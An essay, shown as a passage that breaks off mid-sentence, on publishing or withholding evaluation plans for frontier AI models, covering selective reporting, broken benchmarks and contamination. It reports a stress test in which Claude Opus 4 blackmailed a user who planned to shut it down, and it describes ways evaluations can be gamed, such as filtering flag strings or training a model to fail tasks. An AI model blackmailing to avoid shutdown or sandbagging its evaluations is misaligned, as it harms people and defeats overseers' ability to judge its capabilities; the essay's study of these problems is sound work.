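# Publishing or Withholding Agreed Evaluation Plans for Frontier AI Models

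## What an evaluation plan contains and who can see each part

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into computers or whether it lies to its users. Developers act on the results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), if a model is very capable at hacking, the company might make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, and if a model misbehaves, the company might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

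Companies run these tests in-house, and increasingly they also bring in a reviewer (an outside body such as a government institute or an auditor). In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The results often go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in older safety-critical industries start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system.

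An evaluation plan records what the developer and reviewer have agreed, before any results exist, to measure, how they will measure it, and what they will conclude from each possible outcome. Agreeing on this before the model is finished leaves more time for testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers who start designing a test when the model arrives will spend that week on design. Early agreement also makes it harder to pick tasks that produce a desired result. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, which is much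 easier once they have seen the model's results. OpenAI has endorsed at least part of this approach, saying in September 2026 that AI companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

("Finished" is a slippery word here. The company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. A plan that waits for the final version of the model comes too late for the first of these.)

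### Methods, test material and results

| Part of the plan | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Methods | The risk addressed, the types of task, elicitation, the scoring rule, the threshold and the decision rule |
| Test material | The questions and tasks themselves, the answers, the grading instructions and the test environments (a simulated company network, for example) |
| Results | The overall score, the outcome on each task, the logs of what the model did and the reviewer's conclusions |

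Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The threshold is the score at which the two parties have agreed to treat a capability as present or a safeguard as having failed. The decision rule is what the developer must then do. A plan cannot contain results, only a promise about which results the parties will report and to whom, but people often argue about that promise.

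*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on evaluations, includes an item on whether an evaluation's makers registered a publicly verifiable plan before they built it. The plan should give the scope, the intended claims, the task types, the level of access to the model and the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. These all describe methods rather than test material, so an evaluator could satisfy the checklist without releasing any test questions.

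The borders are messier than the table makes them look. "A task counts as solved if the model finds the hidden password" is a method, but the marking guide for one particular question usually gives away the answer, so it belongs with the test material. (Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, who divide a test into design and content, put even the general scoring rules under content.)

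Publishing full results would also reveal the test, because a full log contains the questions. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, advises evaluators to keep such logs, including everything they sent to the model, because an average score is not enough to interpret a test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) similarly argues that without task-by-task data it is hard to reason about what drives performance. As a compromise, a reviewer could release the outcome for each task by number and category, without its wording. Readers could then see whether a model failed everywhere or only in one area, but they still couldn't spot a broken task.

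### Who sees each part, and when

Different parts of an evaluation plan can be shown to different audiences at different times, so the question of whether the plan "should be public" is incomplete. There are at least five audiences: the reviewer, the developer, approved researchers (such as academics who have signed a confidentiality agreement), the general public, and the model.

Reviewers can see much more than the public. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes an arrangement in which six METR employees get access to Anthropic's models and to information similar to what the company's own risk-assessment team has, except for user data, legal material and details of model architecture. The public gets METR's written analysis, in which Anthropic may ask for redactions within a few predefined categories.

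Unlike the others on the list, the model can see test material without anyone deciding to show it. Published questions, or close copies of them, may end up in its training data, which is called contamination. The model may also look up answers during the test if it has internet access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the shortcuts evaluators should watch for, and recommends turning off access where the task doesn't need it. However, the forum post *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that most AI agents now have internet access in ordinary use, so a test without it measures a different system from the one people will run.

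Dates matter because the same disclosure can be harmless for one model and ruinous for the next:

- Before training, anything the reviewer publishes can enter the training data.
- Between training and testing, the original training data can no longer change, although the developer can still fine-tune the model (give it extra training for a narrow purpose) and the model can still search the web.
- After release, publication can't alter a test that is already over, but the developer's next model may train on the tasks.
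- After the reviewer retires the test, no future score depends on it, and the remaining worry is whether the tasks are dangerous reading in themselves.

Evaluators disagree about whether to publish test data after an evaluation. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes continually supplying new questions and publishing the old ones after each evaluation. According to Truong and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has often kept the data from its long-running tests of face recognition software secret even after the evaluation.

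Different parts of one plan can also come out on different dates. In November 2026, before it had any results to report, Apollo Research announced four claims that it would test from inside OpenAI. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developer's intentions) during internal use. Apollo also announced the redaction rules, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these rules, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

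### Pre-commitment, publication and two kinds of secrecy

Pre-commitment means fixing the plan before anyone has seen results. The plan can stay private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, for example, describes staff writing and approving methods and draft reports, for internal review, before they start work on a model. Publication without pre-commitment is also possible. HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University, has public prompts, outputs and scoring, but running a model through it doesn't commit the developer to a score that would stop a release.

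*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the wanted answer. After trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, the researchers publicly registered their plan on March 25, 2026. It listed the datasets, those 11 configurations, the rules for excluding data, the thresholds and the criteria for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models came out later. Since none of them existed on the registration date, the researchers couldn't have fitted the settings to those models' results.

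Similarly, test material can be secret from the public but not from the developer. Suppose a reviewer writes new tasks, publishes none of them, and sends them to a company's model through the company's own online interface. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the developer receives every prompt in plain text, and the reviewer has to trust contracts and no-logging promises to keep the tasks out of later training. Such a collection is a semi-private test set, meaning that it is unpublished but exposed to a few outside parties.

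The reverse case, in which an outside organisation knows the test material and the developer doesn't, occurs in the testing programme described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Outside organisations submit datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. The data is therefore a held-out test set for the developer. A developer can read anything the public can, so the test stays hidden from the developer only if a restricted group of outsiders can see it, or if it is published after the model has taken the test.

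Keeping a test hidden does not remove the need to commit to a plan. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) observes that closed tests leave developers with the same incentive to try many versions privately and disclose the favourable results.

### An invented cyber plan

The plan below and its numbers are invented for illustration. The plan's structure is partly based on the template by Goemans and colleagues.

1. Risk: the model might enable a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
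2. Tasks: the reviewer writes 100 capture-the-flag tasks, in each of which the model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. Half are about discovering vulnerabilities and half about exploiting them.
3. Elicitation budget: the reviewer has ten working days and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It tunes prompts and tools on 30 separate practice tasks, then allows five attempts at each of the 100 test tasks.
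4. Scoring: software marks a task as solved if any of the five attempts returns the correct flag.
5. Threshold: 20 tasks solved out of 100, or 20%, which is about what apprentices managed with only an internet search.
6. Decision rule: at 20 or more, the developer holds the release until the reviewer has tested the model's safeguards and found them adequate. Below 20, it may release.

For each line of the plan, we can ask what an outsider would gain from seeing it and what a developer could exploit. The developer co-signed the plan, so it knows everything except the tasks themselves, whether or not the plan is published. Publishing the rest adds other readers: critics, rival companies, and future models trained on the text.

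Publishing the line on risk does little harm and helps critics, who can see that it covers a non-expert attacker but not a well-resourced state, and that it doesn't mention phishing or writing malware. A developer could work on the named risk and neglect the others whether or not the plan is published. The reviewer may still want to withhold the full analysis behind the line because, as the AI Security Institute notes, detailed risk modelling often relies on highly sensitive information about paths to harm.

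The benefits and risks of publishing the tasks depend almost entirely on whether the reviewer publishes a description or the tasks themselves. A description lets outsiders judge coverage, which matters because the institute has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about another. The full tasks would let outsiders find broken or trivial ones. They would also let the developer train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then no longer measure the capability. Because a low score permits release, a developer that wanted to cheat would train the model to fail these particular tasks, rather than inflate its score, which is the usual worry. Accidental contamination would more likely raise the score and cause a false alarm.

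The elicitation budget can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with an independent 4% chance of success on every attempt at every task would be expected to solve 1 − 0.96^*k* of the tasks in *k* attempts, which is 4% with one attempt, about 18% with five and about 34% with ten. It would be under the threshold with five attempts and well over it with ten, so an outsider can't interpret the threshold without knowing the budget. A record of the search for prompts would also help. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out, in a different setting, that a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern. A developer could exploit the budget by staying quiet about a technique that it knows would raise the score and that the reviewer hasn't budgeted for. Publication makes that somewhat harder, because outside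 experts can point out what is missing.

Scoring tasks automatically by flag leaves little room for argument afterwards. Outsiders who read the rule will notice that it gives no credit for partial progress. A model that completes nine steps out of ten on every task would score zero and seem less dangerous than it is. A developer who knew the format of the flags could exploit it by adding a crude filter that blocks such strings, which would bring the score to zero without reducing the model's hacking ability. The reviewer can publish the rule and withhold the format along with the test material.

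A public threshold prevents the most obvious form of cheating, in which a developer sees a score of 24 and then decides that the danger begins at 30. Outsiders can also question whether apprentices really solve about 20 tasks. But a known threshold gives a developer a reason to aim just under it, and random variation between runs makes that easier. A model with an independent 24% chance of solving each task will still score below 20 in roughly one run out of seven. A developer who could run the test three times and report only the lowest score would get under the threshold more than a third of the time. The invented plan doesn't limit the number of runs, and a careful outside reader would probably notice that.

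The decision rule is the part of the plan that lets outsiders hold the developer to account, provided they also know the score. Releasing a model that scored 24 without a safeguard test, for example, would clearly break the rule. The word "adequate" weakens the rule, because the developer can negotiate its meaning privately after a bad result. Publishing the rule can also reveal information about the score, which a developer might dislike even more. Once rivals and investors know that a score of 20 means a delay, an unexplained delay gives them a strong hint about the score.

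## The case for publishing: commitment before results and outside checking

Since the developer has already signed the plan, the argument for publishing it is mostly about what everyone else could then do. It goes roughly like this:

1. If outsiders know the plan in advance, neither the developer nor the reviewer can choose the tests, the elicitation or the threshold after seeing results without somebody noticing.
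2. Outsiders find errors that the two parties miss.
3. Hidden tests invite conflicts of interest and give some companies better access than others.
4. People can hold the developer and the reviewer to what they agreed.

Someone who doubts that outsiders find many errors could still want plans published to keep evaluators from making choices after seeing the results. Most of the case for publishing requires only the methods to be public, but readers have to see the tasks themselves to find broken ones.

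### Choosing after the results are in

In the invented plan, the reviewer sets 100 hacking tasks, and the developer holds the release if the model solves 20 or more. Suppose a model truly solves 22% of tasks of this kind, so the developer ought to hold it. If the model has an independent 22% chance on each task, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.22 × 0.78), or about 4.1, and falls below 20 by chance a little over one time in four. But if the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the reported score falls below 20 about 80% of the time, because the chance that all five scores reach 20 is only 0.72⁵, or about 0.2.

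A reviewer who wants an alarming result can run the test several times and report the highest score. A model with a true success rate of 18% reaches 20% in about one run out of three, but the highest of five runs reaches 20% about 87% of the time.

Running the test five times isn't a problem if the plan specifies the number of runs and how the parties will combine them. If the plan is to average all five, the model at 22% falls below the threshold only about 13% of the time, which is less often than with a single run.

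The 80% figure is right only if the five runs are independent, and repeated runs on the same tasks aren't. Part of the luck in a score comes from which 100 tasks the reviewer happened to write, which doesn't change between runs. Suppose the model always solves 10 of them, never solves 66, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 24. Its expected score is still 22, but only the results on those 24 tasks vary between runs. A single run then scores below 20 about 15% of the time, and the lowest of five does so about 57% of the time. If the model either always or never solved each task, every run would give the same score.

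A developer who wants more variation in scores can change the set-up between runs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold (the software that controls a model and gives it tools) changed GPT-5's score on one coding test by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The example above involved a different kind of test, but 11 points is more than twice the standard deviation in that example. If a plan doesn't specify the scaffold, a developer who chooses it after seeing the results could raise the score more than by rerunning the test many times.

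Reviewers can adjust tests too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 responded with blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that when a model chose a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the scenario to rule it out. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says they were very open that this was a stress test. Closing off options seems a reasonable way to discover what a model might do under pressure, but it would be a bad way to estimate how often models do it, so readers need to know which question the researchers set out to answer.

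#### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known study of selective reporting on an AI test is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examines Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking run by LMArena. The site shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used about 5,800 comparisons collected from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models, and found 27 from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A provider could test many variants in this way and publish the score of only one.

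This is a problem because the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single score would be, even if all the variants are equally good. To see whether this matters in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

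They also simulated larger numbers of variants, but these figures are hard to use. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

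In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisation objects that Singh and colleagues chose the variance in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the variance determines the answer. Its own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. (Singh and several of her co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, which they acknowledge.)

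LMArena is probably right that the simulation exaggerates the effect. Its point about confidence intervals doesn't help its case much, though, because a provider that picks its best score is exploiting random differences between equally good models. LMArena had first replied that it only publishes the score of the model that the company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this skipped the most interesting problem, which is that companies can submit dozens of models, publish the best one and quietly drop the rest.

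New votes correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena if they keep coming. A test for dangerous capabilities usually has no such correction, because the reviewer runs it in a short period before release and the developer then acts on the result. Selection could therefore do more damage in a safety evaluation than it did on the leaderboard, although the study is about a different kind of test.

#### Whether a private plan would do

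A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why the plan needs to be public. If the developer and the reviewer sign a private agreement to report the average of five runs, the developer has already given up the option of reporting the lowest score.

Two parties who can agree on a plan privately can also amend it privately, and sometimes both will want to, because the developer wants to release its model and the reviewer wants access to the next one. If only they have copies of the plan, nobody else can tell whether "average of five" was in the original or they added it later. Outsiders also can't notice that a result is missing if they never knew about the test. Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the site themselves to estimate how many variants companies had tried.

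A third party needs to be able to check what the plan said and when. Publishing the plan is the simplest way to allow this, but a regulator could keep a copy instead, or the parties could keep the plan secret and publish a hash commitment, which is a short code computed from the document that later proves nobody has changed it.

### Errors that the two parties miss

In mid-2026, two well-known tests turned out to be full of errors. One was public and the other mostly hidden, so they allow a rough comparison.

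In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and automatic tests check whether the changes work. The public part has 731 tasks. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, which had flaws and contamination, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

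The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the count at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some of the automatic tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and others were so lax that incomplete work passed.

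FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of which Epoch AI keeps private. When it launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on June 12. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original 350.

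An outside company found the errors in the public test, SWE-bench Pro, while the organisation that wrote the hidden test, FrontierMath, found that test's errors itself. The errors in SWE-bench Pro stood for at least eight months, the period in which OpenAI says frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The errors in FrontierMath stood for up to 19 months, though some were more recent because Epoch added problems after the launch.

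This comparison only weakly favours publication. It covers just two cases, and an error in a research-level mathematics problem is probably harder to spot than one in a software test. Both reviews also relied on AI tools, and OpenAI says better models have recently made such flaws easier to find, so perhaps neither test could have had a cheap, thorough audit in 2024. SWE-bench Pro's errors also remained after months of public access and heavy use.

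The two cases differ more clearly in who could check the work. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can examine the same public tasks. For most of FrontierMath, outsiders have to rely on Epoch for the error rate, and the rate it gave in 2024 was too low by a factor of about eight if its sample was representative. There's no sign of dishonesty, and Epoch published the correction itself, but for a year and a half only a small group could have contradicted the 2024 figure.

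Public tests also let outsiders check scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes how CAIS staff reran the test, reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and fixed several problems in the testing software. A rerun like this is useful, but it would also reproduce the errors in the tasks.

Errors that lower scores are especially worrying for a release decision. Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks in the invented plan are broken so that no correct solution counts. A model that solves 25% of the sound tasks would then be expected to score 17.5, and the developer could release it. FrontierMath's errors also lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, although their ranking was similar. An error that lowers every score by the same amount matters little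 when comparing models, but it can change a release decision that depends on a fixed score.

(The errors in SWE-bench Pro are less one-sided. If all 200 tasks on OpenAI's lower count had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 73%. A frontier model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks.)

#### Flaws in the methods

Publishing only the methods wouldn't have revealed any of these broken tasks. But methods can also be flawed, and outsiders can spot some of those flaws more easily than insiders can.

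In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised published "scheming evaluations", which test whether a model secretly does things people don't want. According to Transformer, they said many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. A control condition here is a comparison that could rule out an innocent explanation, such as the model just following instructions. A reader can notice that a study has no control condition without seeing its prompts.

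Several researchers replied that the criticism didn't apply to everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, felt that people were lumping his work in with weaker studies, though the institute's researchers had noted that a 2024 paper of his had a strong control condition and acknowledged that many of their complaints applied only to some of the literature. The exchange worked more or less as scientific criticism should, but it came after the blackmail study had already produced alarming headlines and a mention in Congress. If researchers publish their methods before running an experiment, critics can ask for a control condition while there's still time to add one.

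Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a way to make such gaps easier to find. They want regulators to require that developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
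- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, so that a model which fails the former can't do the latter.
- The elicitation was good enough to bring out what the model can do.

The invented plan makes all of these assumptions without stating any of them. Its stand-in assumption is that a model that can't capture flags can't help anyone attack real infrastructure. That would be false if the model could talk an employee into giving up a password, which doesn't require any skill at capturing flags. Stating the assumption would take one sentence, and a security expert could then object to it.

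Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, particularly those about AI systems acting on their own. One example is the assumption that smaller models will show warning signs in time for evaluators to catch them before dangerous capabilities arrive. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development wherever the justification is inadequate, which could stop a great deal of AI work. A reader who finds that unacceptable could still adopt the list of assumptions without the requirement to halt. Barnett and Thiergart want the list to be public unless publishing it would be unsafe, for example because an assumption would alert attackers to a new method.

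#### Whether enough people can judge a plan

Outside checking requires people with the right expertise and a reason to spend the time. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, looked at some of FrontierMath's research-level problems before the launch and said they weren't really in his area. For a plan about biological weapons or attacks on power grids, few people could judge the tasks, and many of them probably already work for developers or reviewers. The work can also be extensive, as in OpenAI's audit, which needed five engineers for each of 286 tasks. Cohere's researchers began their investigation because they thought the leaderboard was showing one of their own models to too few users.

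A few checkers may be enough, provided that they can publish what they find. The general public doesn't need to understand a plan if people with opposing interests do. Once the checkers publish their findings, other people can check those too, whatever the checkers' motives. For example, LMArena publicly disputed Cohere's figures, and readers can work out for themselves that the simulated gains are inconsistent with each other.

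Still, this objection seems largely right about what happens by default. Publishing a plan lets outsiders check it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. A reviewer who wants errors found would probably have to pay for it, for example with a reward for each one, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. Even then, a reward only attracts people who are allowed to see the problems.

### Conflicts of interest and unequal access

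OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but few people knew this at first. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

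Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the launch in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed before announcing a new model, o3, in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them until people complained. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays a claim that most of them had believed only Epoch would use their work.

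The o3 announcement made this a practical concern as well as a matter of courtesy. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI said that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals scored around 2%. In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of o3 and got a score closer to 10%. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and the set of problems had changed in the meantime, so the whole gap may have an innocent explanation. The 50 problems with withheld solutions would have been a useful check on the original claim, but Epoch was still finalising them when it published its clarification.

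None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. In the discussion under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't, and one commenter urged it to get that in writing. But a company can benefit from access to a test without training on it. A commenter on another post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, pointed out that being able to run the test at any time makes it easier for OpenAI to improve its models, because it can keep whatever changes raise the score. This is the same selection problem, spread over months of development. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer with the same access could keep whatever changes lower the score.

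Most of the objections concerned who paid, who owned the problems, who could see which parts, and who could block disclosure. Epoch could have published this information without revealing any of the problems, if OpenAI had agreed. In an evaluation plan, it would take up a few lines next to the methods.

#### Companies that write the tests and serve the developers

Bansal and Maini have a more general worry about private data curators, the companies that build hidden tests. Truong and colleagues, who cite them, explain that a company may both write a test and grade models on it while selling access or advice to the developers. The test could then favour paying clients, even if nobody makes a corrupt decision. For example, if the same staff write training examples for one developer and test questions for all of them, that developer's models could have an advantage because the questions resemble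 the examples they were trained on.

A curator can easily favour one model through the choice of questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives the example of two models that each solve half of a large pool of tasks. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first appears far better, although they are equally able. Readers can't detect this from the scores alone, but it would be obvious if they knew how the curator selected the tasks. The curator could publish the selection rule without publishing any tasks.

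Unequal access can be valuable as well. On Chatbot Arena, companies see the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received about 30% between them. To measure the data's effect, they trained models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI system, so the result is weak evidence about scores on the leaderboard itself. That objection is fair, but the experiment does suggest that a developer can gain a lot on one set of questions by practising on similar ones, which matters to a reviewer whose test is mostly hidden.

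Publishing the tasks would give everyone equal access, but it would also let everyone train on them, which would ruin the test. A government reviewer with nothing to sell might be a better solution, though critics have objected to the US institute's private benchmarks too. Neither point is a reason to hide the terms of access. Whoever administers the test, the plan can include who paid for it, who has seen the tasks, and how often the developer may run it. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and readers may not know how much to discount a result because of it, but they can at least ask for a second test by someone else.

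### Holding the parties to what they agreed

Checking whether a company followed a published decision rule takes much less expertise than judging whether the rule was good. For example, a journalist who can't assess hacking tasks can still compare a model's score with the threshold and check when the model was released.

A public plan can also protect the reviewer. Apollo Research, which builds scheming evaluations, wrote in January 2024 that evaluations need to be especially trustworthy when a decision not to release a model would cost a company a lot of money, because the company may fight the decision in court. Apollo thought evaluations weren't yet trustworthy enough for this, as Transformer notes. A reviewer would have a stronger case if the developer had publicly accepted the decision rule before either of them saw the results.

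LMArena's response to outside complaints was fairly encouraging. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. According to its September 2025 policy, it now records all changes to its methods in a public log. But it didn't accept the main demands from Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena said instead that it would make clear that every provider may test multiple variants. A developer with a finished and very expensive model might also be less dependent on its reputation than a leaderboard is. Publication makes it easier to see that somebody has broken a promise, but someone else has to impose the penalty.

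#### Results just beneath the threshold

A threshold of 20 gives a developer a reason to aim for 19. Hiding the threshold from the public doesn't remove that incentive for the developer that signed the plan, because it already knows the number. Publication matters more for other developers if the reviewer intends to use the same threshold for them.

One remedy is to lower the threshold to allow for luck. Suppose the developer in the invented plan must hold the release if the model solves 14 or more tasks, although the parties are still worried only about models that truly solve at least 20%. If the tasks are independent, a model that truly solves 22% would avoid a hold about 2% of the time, or about 8% if the developer could report the lowest of five independent runs. The lower threshold would also cause many false alarms, since a model that truly solves 15% would be held about two times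 out of three. It also wouldn't prevent a developer from deliberately training its model to fail.

Publishing the thresholds helps outsiders a little in detecting suspicious results, as long as the scores are public too. If the threshold is 20, and a dozen models score 17, 18 or 19 while hardly any score 20, 21 or 22, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the pattern isn't luck. They can't look for this pattern if the thresholds are secret.

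#### Plans that turn out to be wrong

A published plan may also be harder to change. A reviewer who read OpenAI's recommendation in February 2026 might have announced a plan that used SWE-bench Pro with a fixed threshold. By July the reviewer would have known that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Keeping the plan would mean relying on a bad test, but changing it would look like changing the standard to get a preferred result, and whichever party benefited from the errors could insist on the original agreement. If the plan had been private, the two parties could simply have fixed it.

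A reviewer could amend a plan the way Epoch revised FrontierMath. Epoch kept the old version available, gave the new one a number and a date, and reported how many problems it had corrected and removed. If possible, the reviewer would amend the plan before testing the new model. If results already exist, the reviewer could report them under both versions of the plan, so that readers can see whether the amendment changed the decision.

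A plan also can't anticipate everything worth testing. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, agrees that the field needs more rigorous experiments but thinks it will also keep needing faster, less rigorous exploration, because models change so quickly. The parties could allow for this by stating which tests decide the release and letting the reviewer run others. An alarming result from an unplanned test should probably be able to delay a release. But a reviewer who runs enough unplanned tests will eventually find something alarming by chance, so the plan should require the reviewer to report how many it ran.

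## The case for withholding: models trained on the test

Most of the benefits of publishing a plan come from publishing its methods. The best reason for secrecy applies mainly to the test material, because a model may train on it once it is public. This contamination lets the model answer from memory, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on unseen tasks, which is what the reviewer wants to know.

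### How tasks get into training data

Web scraping is probably the most common way developers accidentally train models on tests. The huge amounts of internet text they use include published tests and often the tests' source material. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI and a team of engineers selected from a larger collection of problems reported in 12 open-source projects. The reports and fixes were online before anyone turned them into a test, so hiding the list of tasks wouldn't have kept the answers out of training data. OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password. It also recommends strictly filtering training data to remove files that contain a canary string (a unique run of characters that test-makers include to mark the file), though this depends on developers being willing to cooperate.

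A developer can also train on the test deliberately. It would need the tasks themselves, which it might get from a publication, a leak or a contract like the one that gave OpenAI access to most of FrontierMath.

Even if the reviewer publishes nothing, a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every task and could log it and train on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in which AI systems solve visual puzzles, describes two unpublished sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers have sent one, the semi-private set, through companies' commercial interfaces, so it carries some risk of leakage. They keep the other fully private and use it for the final scores.

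Finally, a developer that knows only a test's methods can train a model on similar tasks. Someone who reads that a test consists of capture-the-flag tasks, half on discovering vulnerabilities and half on exploiting them, can write a thousand such tasks for a model to practise on. This can change the score a great deal, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because the developer never sees the test material. In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Singh and colleagues, practice on similar questions roughly doubled a model's win rate.

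Whether training on look-alike tasks is cheating depends on how broadly the model improves. If the thousand practice tasks make it better at hacking in general, its higher score is accurate. If they only teach it the conventions of capture-the-flag exercises, the score overstates its hacking ability, and the reviewer won't discover this by adding more tasks of the same type.

Publishing only the methods therefore makes it easier to train a model on look-alike tasks, but has little effect on scraping or deliberate training on the test itself, unless the methods name a public source for the tasks. The developer that signed the plan has read the methods, so it can already train on look-alikes. Publication lets its rivals do the same, which matters if the reviewer intends to use the same plan for them. Publishing the test material makes scraping and deliberate training possible for everyone,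 and makes good look-alikes easier to write.

### What memorised answers do to a score

Suppose that a model can truly answer 40% of questions of some kind. It has memorised a fifth of the questions on a test, and gets those right 95% of the time. Its expected score is

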